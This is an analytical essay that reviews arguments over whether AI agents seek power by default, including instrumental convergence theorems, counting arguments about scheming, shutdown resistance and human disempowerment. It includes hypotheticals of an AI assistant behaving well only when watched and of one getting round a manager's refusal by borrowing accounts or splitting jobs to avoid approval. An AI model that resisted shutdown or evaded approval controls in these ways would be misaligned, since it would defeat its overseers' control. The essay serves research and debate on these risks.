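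In many simple cases, Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can choose between two prizes if she keeps her desires, but will certainly take the first prize if she changes them. Gallow shows that she is more than 50 percent likely to keep her desires. If all the values come from the same distribution, the probability is 2/3, because two of the three possible results involve keeping them.

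The third bias is toward actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably not take the first prize, since any of the later ones might be better.

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or acquiring resources. Becoming smarter may leave more to chance, because Sia cannot be sure what she would choose afterwards. A bias toward having more choices later can even favor risking death. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, so more of her possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option. If she picks one plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play.

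Even a real bias may not make an action likely. Gallow notes that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either. He concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim about catastrophe.

Gallow and Tarsney mostly answer different questions about survival and resources, so they disagree less than they seem to. Tarsney compares positions an agent could be in, and he acknowledges that real choices rarely let it gain options without giving any up. Gallow compares actions, which have drawbacks and which Sia may like or dislike for their own sake. Tarsney says an agent might have a strong aversion to seeking power, so no goal would be absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, and he suspects the weaker grades of convergence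 would still hold.

### A claim about ignorance

The results support a limited claim. If we know only that an agent has some goals and pursues them well, we should often expect it to prefer a position with more choices, provided it gives up little to get there. Tarsney thinks this is most useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining almost complete control, since nearly any goal is easier to achieve with it. It is much less useful for predicting what agents will do in a world like ours, where many others hold power and trying to gain more is risky.

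We cannot infer what a particular system will do from what holds for most possible goals. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be random or close to it, and that these agents might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power. He adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He is right, but a probability based on ignorance should change as soon as we learn something about the agent.

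Suppose we start with the 3/4 probability that the robot would resist shutdown and then see it comply in a long series of tests. If a robot that would accept shutdown is ten times as likely to produce that record as one that would resist, the odds of resistance fall from 3:1 to 3:10, or about 23 percent. But if a robot that would resist is just as likely to produce the record, because it behaves well whenever people are watching, the probability stays at 75 percent. How far the estimate should move depends on how training shapes a system's goals, which we can't learn by counting possible goals.

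## "By default" as what current training produces

On this reading, "AI systems will seek power by default" is a claim about the systems that current training produces. Developers choose data, decide what to reward and add safety training, and those choices make some goals far more common than others. To check the claim, we would have to examine the trained systems.

Take the robot that can accept shutdown or go to the kitchen, the garden or the garage. If it values the four outcomes at random, it has a 75 percent chance of staying on. Suppose training makes 95 percent of such robots value accepting shutdown above the alternatives and leaves the other 5 percent with random values. The chance that a robot stays on is then 0.05 × 0.75, or 3.75 percent. Most possible goals still favor staying on, because training has changed only how often each goal occurs.

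The 95 percent is invented, and the dispute is over the actual number. The figure describes training runs, not individual machines. If a company trains one system and installs it in a million robots, they all share whatever goals the training produced, so there is a 3.75 percent chance that all of them resist shutdown and a 96.25 percent chance that none do.

"Current" also needs a date. Someone who made this claim in 2021 and someone who denies it in 2026 may both be right, because they are talking about different methods. The claim also needs to specify whether it covers the systems that today's methods have already produced or far more capable systems that the same methods might produce later. Tests of today's systems are direct evidence about the first claim, but they are evidence about the second only if the results would carry over.

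### From possible goals to trained ones

In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Ngo (2021) complained that Bostrom's thesis covers the final goals an AI could have, not the ones likely to arise in systems people build. One reader replied that if the thesis holds for almost all goals, it must hold for trained systems too. Ngo answered, using an analogy he credits to Ben Garfinkel, that almost all the ways to put together a car would leave out the steering wheel, but we can infer very little from this about the cars people make.

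A count of possible goals would be more informative if developers made a system intelligent first and gave it a goal afterward, because they could then in principle give it any goal. Ngo thinks intelligence and goals can be separated this way in some simple programs. If you reverse the scores that a game-playing search program assigns to outcomes, it becomes very good at losing. They are harder to separate in the chess computer Deep Blue, because its designers built in many rules of thumb that help only with winning at chess. In machine learning, one process usually shapes both abilities and goals. An agent rewarded for a very simple task will never acquire complex skills, so that reward cannot produce an intelligent agent devoted to the task.

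Ngo allows for an important exception. Developers might first train a very capable model on a large body of text and only then use rewards to shape its goals. Its abilities would then come mostly from the first stage and its goals mostly from the second. He called it an open empirical question how much each stage affects both its abilities and its goals. Training in Cotra's scenario follows the same order, so the question matters there too.

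Ngo proposed replacing the thesis about possible goals with one about training environments, that many of the environments in which people could train a very general AI would lead it to pursue the same few convergent goals. The agent might learn some other final goal and work out that resources would help with it, or training might make survival, resources or power into final goals, because agents that value them for their own sake score better. Ngo predicts that the second will happen if the environment is rich enough and the task hard enough, and he suspects that humans acquired similar final goals for similar reasons.

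He also gives reasons why the prediction might fail. Training environments differ from the real world, so an agent that has no way to improve itself during training won't learn to value self-improvement. Training also works by small adjustments, which makes it unlikely to find an elaborate strategy such as tampering with the reward, though an agent could still think of one later.

"Many environments" raises the same difficulty as "many goals", since developers don't pick environments at random either. But developers build the environments and can inspect them, so somebody at a company could check whether an agent earned more reward in training when it took extra resources. One reader objected that training may never stop, because developers kept training the Go program KataGo while people were using it. Ngo agreed that there is no sharp line. For a system like that, "what training produces"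 has to mean what training has produced up to some date.

### Counting only the goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to keep the counting method while taking training into account. They consider only the goals under which everything the agent did in training was the best thing to do, which they call the training-compatible goal set. They then assume that the agent is equally likely to end up with any goal in the set.

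Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is to get the coin and an agent whose goal is to reach the end behave identically in training, so both goals are in the set. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or stay on. They assume that it cannot get from there to any state it visited in training. Swapping the values of the new states therefore does not change how well a goal fits the training, and the altered goal stays in the set. If a goal in the set favors shutdown, swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent can revisit produces a goal that favors staying on, because the agent can now collect the higher value repeatedly. If there are *n* such states, every goal that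 favors shutdown has *n* counterparts that favor staying on, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favor staying on. With the kitchen, garden and garage, *n* is 3, and the formula gives the same 3/4 as before.

The figure is a minimum in this model, and the true share can be much higher, because the robot collects the value of shutdown only once but can collect a room's value at every step. Suppose each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. Staying in a room forever is then worth ten times the room's value, so the robot shuts down only if it values shutdown more than ten times as much as the best room. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it shuts down in one case in 4,000. If being off also counted at every step, it would shut down in one case in four. The model's treatment of shutdown therefore strongly favors staying on, for reasons unrelated to training. Krakovna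 and Kramar also assume that no state has a negative value. Without that assumption, a robot that assigns a negative value to every room might prefer to shut down.

The most important assumption is that training leaves the values of new states entirely open. Suppose developers trained the robots to accept shutdown in a warehouse, then moved them to a house. If the lesson carries over completely, 3.75 percent stay on, as before. If it doesn't carry over at all and every robot values the four outcomes in the house at random, 75 percent stay on. If it carries over for half of the robots that learned it, about 39 percent stay on. Krakovna and Kramar prove what follows if nothing carries over. They list their assumptions and call for further work on how likely these are to hold.

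### Many ways to do well in training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argue that current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals, because training rewards behavior and many motives can lead to the same behavior. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, on the book's companion website, they imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It may like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colors, and they think it most likely has a mixture of such preferences. All of these lead to a red barn in training, but they might lead to very different things if the AI became much more intelligent.

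*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* applies the same reasoning to safety training. It grants that modern AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. It argues that an AI that deeply wants to help would behave that way, but so would an AI with stranger drives that coincide with helpfulness under typical conditions. It therefore looks at how AIs behave in unusual conditions to tell the two apart, and describes the results as worrying.

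The argument so far is about training, and it would apply to systems that companies sell. The next step uses the most-goals reading. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that many dangerous strategies are useful for "the vast majority of possible terminal goals". To connect the two claims, they need to show that the goals training produces resemble that majority, not just that they are varied. Dog breeders have produced an enormous variety of dogs, but none with wings, and training could likewise produce varied goals that are unlike most possible goals.

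Part of their answer is that a superintelligent AI would care about a hundred, or ten million, strange things, and that keeping today's humans happy and free would not be the best way to achieve any of them. The number of desires matters. If each desire independently has a 10 percent chance of making the AI want ever more resources, an AI with ten desires has a 65 percent chance of wanting them, and an AI with a hundred is almost certain to. But an AI with many desires also has more chances to acquire a scruple like the ones that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. Whether its scruples would be that strong depends on its training, so the number of desires isn't enough to predict how it would behave.

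*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay critical of the book, restates the book's thesis as a prediction about future AIs trained by methods like today's, and objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support it with metaphors rather than a testable theory. The barn example is open to this objection because it shows that a system could acquire odd motives, but not how often training produces them. Parts of the prediction are testable, though. It would count against the prediction if systems with broader training behaved more and more predictably in situations unlike any they had encountered.

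### The dispute over counting arguments

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, is the best-known attack on this kind of reasoning. It criticizes an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape or gain power. Carlsmith set out the argument in his later report. It holds that almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. The argument concludes that there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that do well, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

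Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that researchers trained to add numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that gets those 992 right can give any answer to the rest, so virtually all such functions are useless on new problems, yet networks trained this way do solve them.

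Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks did no better than chance on new data, though they lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. In the case Belrose and Pope illustrate, ordinary training passed by many such networks and reached one that was 98.5 percent accurate on new data.

They blame the principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favor any of them. As with the robot's parking bays, the answer then depends on how we list the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The probability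 that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. Choosing a line "at random" has no single meaning until somebody specifies the method, and the same is true of choosing an AI's goals at random.

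Belrose and Pope also doubt that trained systems contain a goal that could be swapped for another while everything else stays the same. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a program trained on past cases rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They think that if the system searched through enough plans, it would be more likely to settle on one that fools the program, such as cleaning the operating room over and over and never operating, than to blackmail the hospital's administrators into canceling all surgery.

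Evan Hubinger replied in a comment on the essay that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. Many different settings of a network's adjustable numbers can produce the same function, and simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones. If we count settings, we should expect networks to learn simple rules such as addition, so the count no longer implies that they will fail on new problems.

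Steven Byrnes argued in another comment that the worry about scheming still holds after this correction. He reasoned that an AI whose goal is whatever word happens to fill a blank, such as "aardvark" or "abacus", takes less information to specify than one whose goal is helpfulness, because nobody has to say what goes in the blank. If the AI is a capable schemer, it will also give the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so good answers don't rule it out. The argument assumes a powerful AI that can already plan and deceive. Byrnes thought scheming was far beyond the agents that played CoinRun, and he wasn't sure it was a good way to think about today's best language models.

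Another commenter drew a different lesson from CoinRun. Researchers fixed the problem by moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels. A vast number of odd goals would also have fit those levels, but the agent learned to go for the coin. The original failure is also evidence against Krakovna and Kramar's random draw. The agent had learned the wrong goal, but it was simple and closely related to the right one. An agent with arbitrary values for every unfamiliar state would probably have done something stranger than run to the end of the level.

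Belrose and Pope are right that a raw count of goals or functions is a poor guide to training. But their conclusion that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less needs more support, because refuting an argument for scheming only removes one reason to expect it. They do offer some positive evidence against scheming, though very briefly. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it detects a subtle sign that nobody is watching. The evidence that networks learn to add doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, because a schemer would also have learned something general, which is to pursue the same hidden goal in training and afterwards.

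Once we weight each possibility by how likely training is to produce it, the argument becomes a claim about training rather than about most possible goals, and it needs evidence about training. The post on Bertrand's paradox takes roughly this view. In the discussion below it, the post's author points out that of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs. The author adds that nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a process that just as reliably produces AIs that don't kill us. The author thinks counting possibilities provides some evidence, but less the further it strays from how developers train these systems.

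Counting arguments can also support optimism. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues for the safety of a proposed system that only makes predictions, on the grounds that causing certain kinds of harm would require many coordinated errors, so dangerous predictors make up a tiny fraction of all predictors. The paper adds a second premise, that training does not systematically push toward that fraction, because it is designed not to depend on the consequences of the predictions. The safety argument therefore needs a premise about training, as the argument for scheming does. It also covers only systems trained in this way, so it provides little reassurance about agents rewarded for completing tasks.

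Another argument for power-seeking relies on reward instead of counting. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) suppose that a very capable system has acquired far-reaching goals that conflict with what people want. The system will behave well as long as it expects its supervisors to penalize bad behavior. Its good behavior earns high reward, which strengthens the goals that led to it. This explains how such goals could survive training, but not why they would be more common than good ones, since a system that behaves well because it wants to also earns high reward. Ngo and his coauthors argue separately that the harmful goals are likely to arise in the first place, and the case for power-seeking depends on that argument.

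### Understanding a norm and being moved by it

Thorstad doubts that training will go wrong badly enough to produce an AI that threatens humanity. An AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it isn't dangerous. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about avoiding disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it would disempower them anyway. He asks what reason we have to expect errors of that size.

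One traditional answer is that an AI will take its instructions too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors to run more trials. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best available. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans, the model refused and wrote that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He takes this as evidence that people would not have to specify an advanced system's goals with a formula that omits everything else they care about.

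Thorstad gives a similar answer to cases like the agent that collected keys and ignored chests. That agent was very simple and had been trained only on its game, whereas any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He expects such errors to become rarer and milder as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, much as they do in people.

A system can understand a norm without being motivated to follow it. A con artist understands why people value honesty, and that understanding helps him deceive them. A commenter on Ngo's post recalls that Yudkowsky once dismissed the problem because he believed that any AI smart enough to learn what is moral would want to do it. He changed his mind partly because he saw that an AI won't necessarily adopt a goal just because it can represent it. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can recognize a monstrous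 plan when someone describes one, but not what a system would do if it thought of the plan itself in the middle of a long task, with a reward for finishing.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't answer all of Thorstad's case. If an AI understands what people mean, its developers can give it goals in ordinary language instead of reducing them to a formula, which removes one of the traditional reasons to expect disaster. A language model can also act through what it writes, as well as report its views. When software carries out whatever plan the model writes, a model that won't write the plan has refused to act on it. Developers also reward models for following norms as well as for describing them. That gives some reason to expect the norms to influence behavior, though it doesn't show whether the influence would persist in situations unlike the training.

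Some people object that humans seek power because evolution favored it, and that AI systems will have a different history. Carlsmith thinks the stronger versions of this objection point to a real possibility that developers who deliberately try may find it fairly easy to train unintended power-seeking out of a system, in a wide enough variety of situations. Human evolution involved no such effort. Carlsmith's own hypothesis about power-seeking concerns only systems that already have faulty objectives, so it doesn't address how often training produces such systems. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still believe that only 3.75 percent of the robots will stay on.

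## What "power-seeking" can mean

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to forecast sales. The assistant runs on 100 hours of computing time a week, and one Monday it asks its manager for 200. People might call this power-seeking on any of four grounds:

- *Power as an end*: the assistant values control over computers for its own sake. It would want the extra hours even if it had no forecasts left to make.
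- *Power as a means*: the assistant has worked out that more hours would make its forecasts more accurate, and it asks for that reason.
- *Power as options*: the assistant could do more with 200 hours than with 100, so the request widens its options, whatever the reason for it. Perhaps large requests led to higher scores in training, and the assistant picked up a habit of making them without representing what the hours are for.
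- *Power over people*: the manager refuses because the design team needs the hours, and the assistant changes the schedule and takes them anyway.

Power as an end and power as a means are claims about why the assistant acts. Power as options and power over people are claims about the action's effects, on the assistant and on others respectively. An assistant that takes the design team's hours to improve a forecast is pursuing power as a means, widening its options and gaining power over people at once. An assistant that asks out of habit is only widening its options.

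### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues give power as options an exact definition. They start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they turn it into a number for each state an agent could be in:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals *R*, of [*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

- *s* is the state whose power we want to measure, such as having 200 hours.
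- *R* is a possible goal, which gives every state a reward. To take an average over goals, we have to choose how likely each one is.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward counts for 90 percent as much for each step the agent has to wait for it.
- *V*(*s*, *R*) is the largest discounted total of rewards that an agent with goal *R* can expect to collect, starting from *s*.
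- *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start. Turner and colleagues subtract it because the agent is already there and can do nothing about it.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose each state's reward in the world with two rooms and a shutdown state is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. An agent that has shut down collects an average of 0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 5. Subtracting the 0.5 for the starting state leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a power of 0.5. An agent in the lower right spot can stay forever in whichever of two spots has the higher reward. The larger of two random rewards averages 2/3, so the power there is 2/3. The power in the lower left spot is about 0.59, lower than in the lower right because an agent that prefers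 the upper left spot can be in it only every other step.

The same calculation applies to the assistant. If it can settle permanently on either of two projects with 100 hours and on any of five with 200 hours, going from 100 to 200 hours raises its power from 2/3 to 5/6.

These numbers depend on the goals we average over. Turner and colleagues point out that if every goal in the average rewards only shutdown, then shutdown has the highest possible power. They deal with this by rearranging the rewards, as in their theorem about actions. For any starting distribution of goals, the rearrangements that give the lower right spot more power than the lower left spot are at least as numerous as those that give it less.

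By their definition, one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much power. The agent's reasons don't matter. If the assistant asked for more hours only because a coin came up heads, it would still be seeking power. The definition also covers behavior that people would welcome. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot moving through a room will tend not to break a vase right away, because breaking it would remove options. Leaving the vase intact would therefore usually count as seeking more power than breaking it.

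The option that gives an agent more power is also not always the best one for most goals. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a 2019 post that corrects an earlier interpretation of the theorem, gives the example of a student who can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. She can still go to college after trade school, so trade school gives her more power. But if each career is equally likely to be her favorite, two times in three it will be one that requires college, and she will go straight there because trade school would only delay her. Similarly, the assistant might not apply for a larger budget if applying takes a week and most of its jobs fit within the old one.

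### Four ways to compare situations

Tarsney compares how much power an agent has in different situations without giving each situation a number. Each plan the agent could follow from a situation gives every possible final outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power in a situation where it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways.

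Suppose the company will finish exactly one of three projects this year, A, B or C, and the assistant's budget affects which one.

*Inclusion* holds when the larger budget lets the assistant produce every lottery it could produce with the smaller one, and at least one more. For example, the smaller budget might let it guarantee A or guarantee B, while the larger one also lets it guarantee C. An assistant whose favorite is C takes the larger budget, and the others are indifferent. If each project is equally likely to be the favorite and indifferent assistants toss a coin, two thirds of assistants take the larger budget.

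*Interiority* holds when the larger budget lets the assistant go beyond the smaller budget's lotteries in every direction. Suppose each project has a 1/3 chance with the smaller budget, whatever the assistant does. With the larger budget, the assistant can raise any one project's chance to 1/2, which lowers the other two to 1/4 each. Any assistant that prefers some projects to others can then do better with the larger budget, so it takes that budget.

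*Permuted inclusion* requires only that inclusion would hold if we relabeled the outcomes. In Tarsney's example, applied to the projects, the smaller budget gives A a chance of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. The larger budget lets the assistant choose between two lotteries, which give A, B and C chances of either (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels A and B, the smaller budget's lottery becomes the first of these. But an assistant that prefers A to B still takes the smaller budget, and one that prefers B to A takes the larger. The second lottery helps only assistants that prefer B to A, which would have taken the larger budget anyway, so adding it doesn't change how many take that budget.

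*Permuted interiority* combines relabeling with room to move in every direction. Suppose the smaller budget gives A a 60 percent chance and B and C 20 percent each. The larger budget swaps the chances of A and B, but also lets the assistant move up to 10 percentage points from any project to any other. An assistant that cares only about A still takes the smaller budget. One that likes A and B equally takes the larger, because it can move some probability toward or away from C. Because of assistants like the second, more assistants choose the larger budget than the smaller.

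*L*(*X*) is the set of lotteries available with the larger budget, and *L*(*Y*) is the set available with the smaller. The sign ⊂ means that one set is contained in another but not identical to it, and π is some relabeling of the outcomes. Tarsney proves different grades of convergence for different relations. Depending on the grade, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful situation (weak), more likely to choose it (strict), or certain to choose it (absolute).

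| Relation | In symbols | Strongest grade that holds |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | *L*(*Y*) ⊂ *L*(*X*) | Strict |
| Interiority | *L*(*Y*) ⊂ interior of *L*(*X*) | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | π(*L*(*Y*)) ⊂ *L*(*X*) | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | π(*L*(*Y*)) ⊂ interior of *L*(*X*) | Strict |

### Agents that want different kinds of power

None of these relations ranks every pair of situations. A score would, but the one Tarsney considers does not reliably predict what agents will choose. It is the average, over every possible set of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent could give to that set.

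In the earlier example, ruling out one of four outcomes and raising the chance of one outcome to 1/2 both score about 0.65, which suggests that an agent with random goals should be equally likely to choose either. But Tarsney points out that agents can want different kinds of power. An agent that is "easy to please" finds most outcomes nearly ideal, so it mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones. An agent that is "hard to please" finds most outcomes nearly worthless, so it mainly wants to make the few good ones more likely. Given extra computing time, an easy-to-please assistant might make backups, while a hard-to-please one might try for an excellent result that it is unlikely to get.

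A random process can produce agents that are nearly all of one kind or nearly all of the other. Nearly every agent may therefore reject whichever option we rank higher, and ranking the options equal doesn't help. So a complete ranking can't be convergent unless we know something about where the agents' goals came from.

Almost complete control is an exception because an agent that has it doesn't need to choose between kinds of power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An easy-to-please agent could use it to rule out every disaster, and a hard-to-please agent could use it to secure its one favorite outcome. Neither could get a higher expected value in any other situation. No agent is likely to have absolute power in practice, but nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because small changes in the probabilities an agent can give to outcomes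 make only small changes in expected value.

How much an agent would risk for such power depends on what it can expect without it. In a simple case, the agent's favorite outcome has a value of 1, its worst has a value of 0, and an attempt to gain control leads to the favorite if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. The agent then gains from trying whenever its chance of success is higher than the value it expects if it does nothing. That threshold is 10 percent for a hard-to-please agent that expects 0.1, and 95 percent for an easy-to-please agent that expects 0.95. Tarsney accounts for this by making exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very desirable and for cases where seeking power has serious drawbacks.

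### Whether the value of power is trivial

Gallow worries that some definitions make it true by definition that power is worth having. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then more of it obviously helps. But he notes that birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are valuable in the same sense if they come without costs, and we shouldn't conclude that superintelligent robots will seek either. If "power" means having more options, he thinks it is less clear that power is always valuable, because choosing among more options takes more effort and people with fewer options may resent those with more.

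Tarsney replies that his relations, unlike the definition that troubles Gallow, do not depend on what the agent wants. He agrees that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but thinks their consequences are worth knowing. If one situation is more powerful than another in the interiority sense, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept at least a small risk of something bad to reach the more powerful one. This is not true of candles, because an agent with no use for them would not risk anything to get them.

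The results also cover some of the more specific goals on Bostrom's list and elsewhere. For example, free information never removes any of the lotteries available to an agent, since the agent can ignore the information.

The reply answers the charge of triviality, but only by setting a demanding standard for what counts as power. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might expand an agent's lotteries in every direction, but he admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". For example, if a larger computing budget comes with weekly audits, an assistant that wants to work undisturbed may be better off without it. Tarsney also says that real choices rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most actions close off something that another action would leave open. Agents in his model find the best plan without effort, so the model omits the burdens of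 deliberating that Gallow describes. Whether a particular resource would help nearly any agent therefore depends on the resource and on what getting it requires.

*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) argues that the kind of power an AI would predictably seek may differ from the kind people have most reason to fear. Levinstein and Rushing expect an agent with a distant goal to prepare for things going wrong, much as a traveler carries taxi money in case the bus breaks down. Power of this kind is a means to the agent's goal, and its form depends on what that goal is and what else the agent can do. For example, money is useful for many goals, but not especially for becoming a Catholic monk.

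Levinstein and Rushing think the power that matters most for humanity's survival is control over resources people need, including control over what other people do. An AI with the goal of calculating digits of pi could seize the factories that make computer chips, but it might decide it is safer to rely on a healthy economy to keep making and improving chips. They conclude that without knowing an AI's goal, we should be agnostic about whether it would seek the dangerous kind of power. They still put the chance that an advanced system will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 percent.

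### When one agent's gain is another's loss

An agent can gain options without taking any from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the rest would go along with it. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Once people want different things and won't defer to each other, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, because you can get the topping you want only if nobody else can prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others would itself be a convergent goal.

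If the company can rent more computing time, the assistant and the design team can both have more, but if it owns a fixed 300 hours, every hour the assistant gains is one nobody else can use. Even then, the manager keeps control if she grants the assistant's request and can take the hours back on Friday. The design team would have fewer hours because of her decision, which she is entitled to make.

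In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales examines the step from AI systems gaining power to people losing it, which he considers neglected. He first distinguishes power over someone, roughly the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, from the power to do things oneself. Someone can have power over others without disempowering them. For example, an honorable basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but the players consent and the coach uses this power for their benefit. Bales's "power over" is therefore broader than the reading of "power-seeking" as seeking power over people, because it includes control that people have agreed to.

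Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI systems might disempower people:

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance by getting food and shelter, forming social connections and finding meaning.
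- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

These losses can occur separately. If AI systems ran the world and looked after people well, humanity would be disenfranchised, but individuals might still flourish. Domination does not require interference either, because Bales starts from a definition on which being able to control people is enough. He thinks AI systems would plausibly have this ability if they controlled crucial military and economic systems and used that position to gain wealth, technology and political power. He focuses on whether they would use that ability.

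The assistant that takes the design team's computing hours has overridden its manager and forced the team to change its plans. If nobody gave it the authority to do so, this is plausibly a small case of domination, but it is neither incapacitation nor disenfranchisement. Stealing a week of computing time is also far less serious than causing the loss of humanity's future. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extremely strong forms of power, and he considers the case for expecting them to do so speculative.

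### From behavior to motive

An observer can judge whether the request for 200 hours is power-seeking in the options sense by working out what the assistant could do with them. The observer doesn't need to know the assistant's motives to do this, and won't learn them from it. However, Levinstein and Rushing point out that when we measure power by its usefulness for many goals, the result depends on which goals we think the agent might have. If the observer learns that the assistant will only ever make sales forecasts, and that these need no more than 100 hours, the extra hours no longer look like much power.

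To judge whether the assistant has gained power over people, the observer needs to know who lost control and whether they agreed to it. The observer still doesn't need to know why the assistant acted, because a bug in the scheduling software could make the assistant take the design team's hours just as a plan could.

The observer can test whether the assistant wants the computing hours as a means by making them useless for the task. Suppose the company gives it a forecast that extra computing time cannot improve, and explains why. If the assistant stops asking for hours, it was probably asking because it thought they would help. But it might also stop out of trained habit, if it had learned to make large requests only for certain kinds of forecast. A better test would offer something unfamiliar but useful, such as access to a weather database when the task is to predict ice cream sales. An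 assistant that understands its task could see why the database would help and ask for it, while a habit of asking for computing time would not lead to that request.

If the assistant keeps asking for hours that cannot improve the forecast, it may value computing time as an end. It may also have another use for the hours the observer hasn't thought of, or it may not believe the explanation of why they can't help. Showing that it wants power for its own sake requires ruling out every other purpose, which is much harder than finding one purpose that fits. The evidence would be stronger if the assistant accepted a worse forecast in exchange for hours it knew would expire before it could use them.

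Not seeking power is also weak evidence about an agent's motives. Gallow thinks a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values his time more. An assistant that accepts its manager's refusal may understand what it could do with the hours but care more about respecting her decision, or it may expect her to find out if it takes them. To tell which explanation is right, an observer would need to know what the assistant does when it believes she won't find out.

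The observer can learn more if the manager refuses and the assistant tries to get the hours another way, such as by borrowing a colleague's account or splitting the job into pieces too small to need approval. A simple habit of asking for large budgets wouldn't explain that behavior well. The assistant is probably pursuing the hours for a reason, but the observer still can't tell whether it wants them for the forecast, for some other goal, or for their own sake.

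## How an argument slides from one meaning to another

"AI agents seek power by default" can mean twelve different things, because "by default" has three readings and "power-seeking" has four. Each cell of this table gives one of the twelve meanings.

| | No effort | Most goals | Current training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power as an end | Unless somebody prevents it, a capable AI will value power for its own sake. | Most possible goals treat power as valuable for its own sake. | Today's training tends to produce AIs that value power for its own sake. |
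| Power as a means | Unless somebody prevents it, a capable AI will see that power is useful and pursue it for that reason. | With most possible goals, a capable AI would see that power is useful and pursue it for that reason. | Today's training tends to produce AIs that see that power is useful and pursue it for that reason. |
| Power as options | Unless somebody prevents it, a capable AI will act in ways that keep more outcomes within its reach. | With most possible goals, a capable AI would act in ways that keep more outcomes within its reach. | Today's training tends to produce AIs that act in ways that keep more outcomes within their reach. |
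| Power over people | Unless somebody prevents it, a capable AI will take control from people. | With most possible goals, a capable AI would take control from people. | Today's training tends to produce AIs that take control from people. |

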